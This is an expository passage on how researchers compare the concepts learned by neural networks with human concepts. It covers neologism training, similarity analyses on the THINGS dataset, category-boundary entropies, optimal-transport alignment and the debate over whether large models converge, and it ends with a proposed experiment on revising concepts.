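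### New words for a machine's concepts

If a model has concepts that people have never named, describing them in existing words may distort them. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that people will need new words to talk about such concepts with the models.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this with a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. A language model turns every word into a list of numbers before processing it. The researchers added a new word and trained only its numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They used the word in requests such as "Give me a … answer" and paired each request with an answer that showed the intended concept, such as flattery or brevity. They then measured how far the new word moved the model's answers from its usual behaviour towards the examples:

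$$\frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of the examples} - \text{usual score}}$$

The model's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples for one new word averaged 1.2. With the new word, the model's average fell to about 2, closing 98% of the gap. Across seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap, though a word for long answers closed only 36%.

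Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what the new words meant. A model may invent explanations of itself, so they replaced the word in the request with the explanation and checked whether it had the same effect. The longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but some failed to capture what the word did. One word made the model use "like" about as often as the examples did, but the model's description of that word closed only 32% of the gap. The model had learned to follow the pattern without being able to describe it accurately.

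When asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model from the same company, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because to people they seem unrelated to the original word, but they have the same effect on models. People given such an odd request might also guess that the answer should leave things out, so this is worth testing with them.

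If "lack" does mean something different to these models, then a system can learn a word from people and still come to use it in its own way. But most of the concepts in the experiment were human, because the researchers chose them and had another model write the examples. One exception was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability, a property that people have no name for and would find hard to recognise.

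Researchers could combine this method with sparse autoencoders. They could take an item that recurs across seeds but has no obvious name, collect texts in which it is active, and train a new word on them. They could then ask the model to explain the word and test the explanation. It is uncertain how often this would work, because nobody has established when models can describe what they have learned from examples. It would not work for a network like DINO, which has no language, so people would have to learn its concepts from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's.

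## Comparing machine concepts with human ones by experiment

A network like DINO can't explain its concepts, but researchers can show it and people the same pictures and compare their responses, without either having to name anything. Every such comparison misses some differences, so the strength of a claim about a network's concepts depends partly on which comparison was used. It also depends on whether the network had already learned from human labels or text.

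### Two tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis starts with two tables. One lists how similar people find each pair of items, and the other lists how similar the machine's representations of those items are. Here is an invented example with four vessels.

| Pair | People (0 to 10) | Machine (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacup and mug | 9 | 0.95 |
| Soup bowl and salad bowl | 8 | 0.90 |
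| Mug and soup bowl | 5 | 0.50 |
| Teacup and soup bowl | 4 | 0.60 |
| Teacup and salad bowl | 2 | 0.30 |
| Mug and salad bowl | 1 | 0.20 |

The scales have different units, so researchers usually compare only the order of the pairs, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The human and machine rankings differ only in the order of the third and fourth pairs, so $\rho$ = 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

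A 2017 paper, *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, used similarity judgements from 16 people on 92 pictures, which make 4,186 pairs. Deep networks predicted these judgements better than lists of features did, but no better than simple category memberships.

### Choosing the odd one out

People use rating scales in different ways, and some give high marks to everything. Researchers can avoid this by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million such choices, made by 12,340 people, for photographs of 1,854 objects.

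There are 1.06 billion ways to pick three of these objects, so a program had to estimate most of the answers. It describes each object by a list of numbers, none of them negative, and computes the similarity $S_{ij}$ of two objects by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The chance that people choose object $k$ as the odd one out is then

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

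Suppose the similarity is 2 for teacup and mug, 1 for teacup and salad bowl, and 0 for mug and salad bowl. People should then choose the salad bowl 67% of the time, the mug 24% and the teacup 9%.

The program needed 66 numbers, or dimensions, per object, and most of them stood for something recognisable, such as being colourful or related to animals. An earlier version, based on 1.46 million choices, had only 49. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, such as one that had combined "green" and "plant-related". That split came from having more data, so it doesn't show that people's concepts had changed. Anyone who uses this method to track human concepts over time has to keep the number of choices constant.

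The data also cover a particular group of people and a particular set of objects. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports that the participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and that those who gave their age averaged about 37. The objects all have names in American English, so even a machine that has never processed a word is tested on items that people selected by name.

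### The ceiling set by disagreement

No model can predict every choice, because people disagree. In the vessel example, a model does best by always guessing the salad bowl, which is right 67% of the time. Two people picked at random would agree only 51% of the time.

Hebart and colleagues estimated the ceiling for THINGS at about 68%. Their program predicted 64.1% of choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When they estimated how well a person's earlier answers predicted that person's later ones, the ceiling rose to 86.3%. This is probably too high, since the repeats came after only 16 to 20 other questions and people may have remembered their choices. But the gap between the two ceilings is large, and it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, which a machine that matched the average perfectly would still miss.

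### Broad distinctions and fine ones

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested whether models agree with people equally well about broad and fine distinctions. According to the study's 2024 preprint, they collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Some questions used three very different things, some used three members of one category, and some tested the boundary of a category.

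| Type of question | One person with the majority of the others | Models before training on human judgements | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 61.9% | 36.1 to 57.4% | 65.7 to 68.6% |
| Within one category | 65.9% | 46.0 to 62.9% | 58.9 to 62.9% |
| Category boundaries | 89.2% | 70.4 to 93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Some models score higher than people do, but this doesn't mean that they have a better grasp of human concepts. The researchers scored both models and individuals by how often they matched the majority choice, and a model may choose more consistently than an individual. A model that always chose the salad bowl would match the majority every time, while individuals would match it 67% of the time.

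Labels helped less with broad categories than one might expect. A network that had learned to classify pictures from labels scored lowest, at 36.1%, and DINOv2, which had learned without labels or text, scored highest, at 57.4%. A classifier's labels distinguish dogs from fish without grouping them together as animals. The lowest-scoring network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. On category boundaries, however, networks trained to classify labelled pictures or to match pictures with captions scored between 82.0 and 93.7%, near the human figure of 89.2%. A network trained to write captions scored only 70.4%.

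DINOv2's score is among the better evidence that a network can approach people's broad groupings without human help. But the model's developers chose its training images partly because they resembled those in collections such as ImageNet, so people had some influence on what it learned.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then used human judgements to train the models. They first adjusted a large network, already trained on pictures with text, to predict the choices in THINGS. This network sorted ImageNet pictures into clusters. They repeatedly drew two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and used the network to estimate which picture people would choose. Other networks then learned to reproduce these estimates.

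Afterwards, the models were also more uncertain where people took longer to respond. For broad categories, the correlation between model uncertainty and human response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. In 32 of 40 tests, the models got better at recognising a class of pictures from a single labelled example.

Once a model has learned from human judgements, its agreement with people is not evidence that it discovered their concepts itself. The gain in recognition suggests that the human way of organising things is useful for more than imitating people, although people had also chosen the classes to recognise. Ordinary training had not led the models to organise things this way, and training on text as well as pictures doesn't guarantee it either. Two of Google's Gemini models, which learn from both, did at most slightly better on these questions than the better vision models had done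 before the extra training.

### Same choice, different reasons

When asked to pick the odd one out from a hammer, a strawberry and a cherry, a person might choose the hammer because the other two are fruit, while a network might choose it because the other two are red. Their answers would be the same, so this question can't show that their reasons differ.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences by treating a network as another participant. They computed its choices for 20 million sets of three pictures and summarised them in the same way as the human choices in THINGS. Two raters then labelled the resulting dimensions. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, while the network's more often concerned how things look, or mixed the two. Four other networks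 showed the same tendency. The main network had learned from ImageNet labels, so training on labels alone evidently isn't enough to make a network choose on the same basis as people.

A later study with many more networks was more encouraging. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs from THINGS. For each model, they approximated the table of similarities $S$ by

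$$S \approx W W^{\top},$$

where $W$ describes every photograph by 50 non-negative numbers. They then paired each dimension with its counterpart in every other model and averaged the agreement. After a correction for chance, the scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model typically reached 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions differed somewhat between models.

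Online raters looked at the 64 pictures that scored highest on a dimension and said what the pictures had in common. They could make no sense of 78% of the least shared dimensions but only 4% of the most shared ones. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% reflected a kind of object or another concept, sometimes combined with a visual property. Mahner, Lam and colleagues correctly predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices using the more widely shared half of each model's dimensions, and 37% using the other half. Guessing would get 33% right.

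Some of these models had learned from labels, some from captions and some from pictures alone. In a comparison of nine similar networks, those trained without text shared at least as many dimensions with other models as those trained with captions, so the dimensions don't seem to recur because of text. The training task may matter more. Among networks with the same design and the same training pictures, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more shared dimensions than those trained on geometric tasks.

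Mahner, Lam and colleagues suggest that the shared dimensions reflect the visual world itself. Chen and Bonner (2025) support this with brain scans in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They found that the dimensions networks share are also the most similar to human brain activity, and that fewer than ten of them preserve most of a network's similarity to the brain. But nearly all of these networks learned from photographs that people took, and the test pictures show everyday objects. Mahner, Lam and colleagues recommend trying pictures with little relevance to people, which would help separate the influence of the world from that of the photographers.

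### Identical similarities, different boundaries

Suppose five vessels are 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 centimetres wide, and two learners judge similarity only by the difference in width. Their similarity tables are identical, so the correlation between them is 1, and they make the same odd-one-out choices. But one learner calls any vessel up to 9 centimetres wide a cup, and the other any vessel up to 11 centimetres. They disagree about whether the 10-centimetre vessel is a cup, and no test of similarity will detect this. Similarly, the English, Chinese and Spanish speakers in Malt's study sorted containers alike but named them differently.

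To compare boundaries, researchers have to look at which items each learner groups together. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, did this for more than 40 language models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from the classic studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They used a clustering program to divide each model's representations of the words into as many groups as there were human categories. They then scored how well the groups matched the human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for a perfect match.

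All the models did better than chance, and their best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, a fairly small model from 2018, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, older programs that represent words by the words that occur near them, came close to recent models. The broad categories are apparently easy to recover from text, where people have already used them.

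The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the representation of "robin" was to that of "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical robins are. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2. But the representations of two words can also be close because the words often occur in the same sentences, so this measure may underestimate what the models have learned. A model could correctly answer that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin and still do badly on it.

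### Compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues interpret the mismatch as a difference in priorities. They say that language models compress information more efficiently, while people keep more detail at the cost of efficiency. To measure this, they gave each way of grouping the items $X$ into categories $C$ a score, where lower is better:

$$L = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

$I(X;C)$ is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. $D$ is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category, and $\beta$, which they set to 1, is the weight on this distance. For six vessels, $I$ is 0 if they are all in one group, 0.92 bits if they are split into two cups and four bowls, and 1.58 bits if they are split into three pairs. Splitting items into smaller categories therefore raises $I$ but usually lowers $D$.

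The groups derived from the models all scored better than the human categories. However, the researchers measured distances within each model's own representation and formed the groups with k-means, a clustering program that works by making the squares of those distances small, so the human categories were likely to score worse. If people classify whales as mammals because of their biology, while a model represents "whale" as close to "shark", the human category scores worse because it contains information that the model's distances don't reflect. Shani and colleagues may be right that people sacrifice compactness for flexibility, but a fairer test would use distances that favour neither side, for example by drawing on the human judgements in THINGS as well as the models' representations.

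### Telling a split from a merge

A single score for agreement doesn't show whether a machine has divided a human category or combined two of them. Two conditional entropies can separate these cases. If $H$ is the group people put an item in and $M$ is the machine's group, the first is

$$H(M \mid H) = -\sum_{h,m} P(h,m)\,\log_2 P(m \mid h),$$

the average uncertainty about the machine's group, in bits, once we know the human one. The second, $H(H \mid M)$, is the uncertainty about the human group once we know the machine's.

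Suppose people divide six vessels into two cups and four bowls, while the machine keeps the cups together but divides the bowls into two pairs. If we know what people call a vessel, we can identify the machine's group for a cup, but a bowl could be in either of two equally likely groups, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Four of the six vessels are bowls, so the average uncertainty is 4/6 × 1 = 0.67 bits. If we know the machine's group instead, there is no uncertainty about what people call the vessel, because each group contains only cups or only bowls.

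| What the machine does | Its groups | Machine given human (bits) | Human given machine (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with people | 2 cups; 4 bowls | 0 | 0 |
| Splits the bowls | 2 cups; 2 bowls; 2 bowls | 0.67 | 0 |
| Merges everything | 2 cups and 4 bowls | 0 | 0.92 |
| Shifts the boundary | 2 cups and 1 bowl; 3 bowls | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Groups by something unrelated | 1 cup and 2 bowls; 1 cup and 2 bowls | 1.00 | 0.92 |

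Researchers have to report the uncertainty in both directions. If a machine put every vessel in its own group, knowing the group would leave no uncertainty about the human category, but knowing the human category would leave 1.67 bits of uncertainty about the group. If people are evenly divided about one of the six vessels, at least 1/6 of a bit (about 0.17 bits) of uncertainty about the human category remains however well the machine sorts. Researchers can estimate this minimum by asking people the same questions repeatedly.

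The entropies don't show why a category split, because dividing the bowls by colour gives the same 0.67 bits as dividing them by whether they have a handle.

### Matching without a shared dictionary

In all these comparisons, researchers know which machine item matches which human item. In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) asked whether the relations within each system are enough to work out these matches.

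Suppose one system, learned from text, contains the words "cup", "saucer" and "plate", with similarities of 0.8 for cup and saucer, 0.6 for saucer and plate and 0.3 for cup and plate. Another system has three unnamed picture concepts, A, B and C, with similarities of 0.7 for B and C, 0.5 for A and C and 0.2 for A and B. The order of the similarities matches only if B is the cup, C the saucer and A the plate. If two of the similarities were equal, however, two assignments would fit equally well.

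Roads and Love tested this idea on concepts from text, images and sound recordings. They generated thousands of assignments with different numbers of mistakes and checked whether those that fitted the similarities better were also more accurate. The correlation between fit and accuracy was 0.16 for 10 concepts and rose to 0.67 for 30, 0.96 for 100 and 0.98 for 300. With more concepts, each has a more distinctive pattern of relations. Swapping two similar concepts, such as pear and apple, reduced the fit by 0.16% on average, while swapping two dissimilar ones, such as pear and violin, reduced it by 1.31%.

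This problem is harder for children because they start with few concepts. Roads and Love found that small sets of words that children learn early are easier to match than small random sets. They suggest that children may learn these words first because the relations between them are distinctive, or that parents may favour such words.

The study shows that enough information exists to identify the right assignment, but it doesn't provide a way to find it. For 300 concepts, the number of possible assignments has 615 digits. The concepts also came mostly from human labels. The image system, for example, recorded which labelled kinds of things appeared in the same photographs. Roads and Love repeated the analysis with a network that had learned from pixels alone, and the match with text was still fairly good, but they still represented each concept by a picture from a class that people had defined.

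One-to-one matching also can't express a split. Optimal transport can, because it allows an item in one system to correspond partly to several items in the other. In the version known as Gromov–Wasserstein, a program looks for the shares $T_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} \big(D_{ik} - D'_{jl}\big)^2\, T_{ij}\, T_{kl}.$$

Here $D_{ik}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $k$ in the first system, $D'_{jl}$ is the distance between $j$ and $l$ in the second, and $T_{ij}$ is how much of $i$ corresponds to $j$. The total for each item is fixed. If a machine has two groups of bowls that are close together and far from its cups, the program can assign half of the human concept "bowl" to each group. The program may find a poor solution, so researchers run it from many random starting points.

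The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) lists studies that matched networks with human behaviour, and one person's brain activity with another's, without telling the program which items correspond. In 2025, Soh Takahashi and colleagues applied optimal transport to THINGS. A network that had learned from pictures with captions matched people well, down to individual objects. Self-supervised networks matched less well, but their clusters still resembled people's broad categories. These results fit the view that a machine can find broad categories in pictures but needs language, or something with the same function, to find many of the finer ones.

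### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, and people have learned the same model of reality, better models should arrive at human concepts by themselves.

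Huh and colleagues' main test used photographs with captions. For each photograph, they found the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to that photograph's caption, and counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. With 1,024 photographs, two unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours. They found that better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. But they acknowledged that the overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that it was unclear whether this counts as strong agreement.

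Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some of the evidence is an artefact of model size. Models with more numbers per representation look more similar by chance on measures that compare whole similarity tables. Deeper models also tend to score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two 30-layer models, that means picking the highest of 900 scores.

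To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their photographs, and recomputed the score many times. If $\tau$ is a level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right).$$

With a $\tau$ of 0.40, a score of 0.50 falls to 0.17. When they report the best match between layers, they also take the best match for each shuffle.

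After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and a common measure that compares whole similarity tables fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, which they call Aristotelian, that models increasingly agree on which items are near each other but not on how far apart they are.

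Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the best match between layers can itself remove the trend, so the whole structure may still converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models converge to.

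Some similarity may also come from the models' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a similarity measure, while trained models scored 0.612. Shuffling can't remove this agreement, because two untrained models of similar design process the same input in similar ways. Researchers therefore also need an untrained baseline, as they do with probes. The problem doesn't affect every measure equally. In the study by Mahner, Lam and colleagues, untrained networks shared almost none of the dimensions found in trained vision models.

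Even if the models do converge, that would not show where their concepts come from. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. The models may agree because they all learned from records made by humans. The language models in these tests learned from text, and some of the vision models learned from labels or captions. The most relevant comparisons involve vision models like DINOv2, which learned without labels or captions.

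A human benchmark would make the low scores easier to interpret. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, asked 63 people to judge the similarity of 100 photographs of scenes and, separately, of 100 sentences describing them. Such data could show how many neighbours pictures and captions share in people's judgments. If the human figure were also low, 0.16 might be a good result. But models can share all their neighbours and still draw different boundaries, as the two learners with the five vessels did.

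### A test that gives both sides something to revise

These experiments compare people and machines at a single point in time. To find out whether a machine revises its concepts when people do, researchers would have to test the people and the machine before and after a change. They could use silent video of kitchens and a machine trained only on earlier video of the same kind, without captions or any component trained on labels.

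1. Several hundred people who speak different languages sort a set of vessels twice, a week apart. The difference between the two sessions shows how much their answers vary when nothing has changed. Many copies of the machine, trained from different random seeds, sort the same vessels.
2. Half of the people and half of the copies then watch videos in which soup bowls with handles have become common and people drink from them. The others watch the old mix. The machines continue to learn from the videos.
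3. Everyone sorts the vessels again, along with new borderline ones that appeared in none of the videos.
4. All of them return to the old mix for a month and sort once more, to show whether the change lasts.

The conditional entropies can describe the change. If people start with two cups and four bowls and then separate the two bowls with handles, the uncertainty about the new groups given the old ones is 0.67 bits, and the uncertainty about the old groups given the new ones is 0. A machine that divided the same four bowls by colour, with one handled bowl in each pair, would produce the same two numbers. Researchers therefore also have to compare the machine's new groups with people's. The uncertainty about the machine's new groups given people's would be 0.67 bits if the machine divided the bowls by colour and 0 if it divided them by handles.

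Changes in blurred boundaries require a graded measure. For each vessel $i$, let $p(i)$ be the share of people who group it with the ordinary bowls, and let

$$\Delta_i = p_{\text{after}}(i) - p_{\text{before}}(i).$$

The researchers can compute the same quantity across the copies of the machine and correlate the two sets of changes. The correlation between two halves of the human group shows how high a correlation to expect. Control participants who saw the old mix should show little change. The rule for choosing the number of clusters has to stay the same, because changing it might make the clustering program produce a split by itself.

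People also revise concepts because others tell them to. In a further condition, the participants could vote on whether soup bowls with handles count as mugs, and everyone would then have to follow the result. A machine that received only silent video could not predict the vote. If a second machine that also heard the discussion changed its groups to match the result, the difference between the two machines would measure what language contributed. Researchers could also compare the machine's groups with those of people who speak different languages. If a machine that had never received a word matched English speakers better than Mandarin speakers, the researchers should check whether the difference came from whose kitchens they had filmed.
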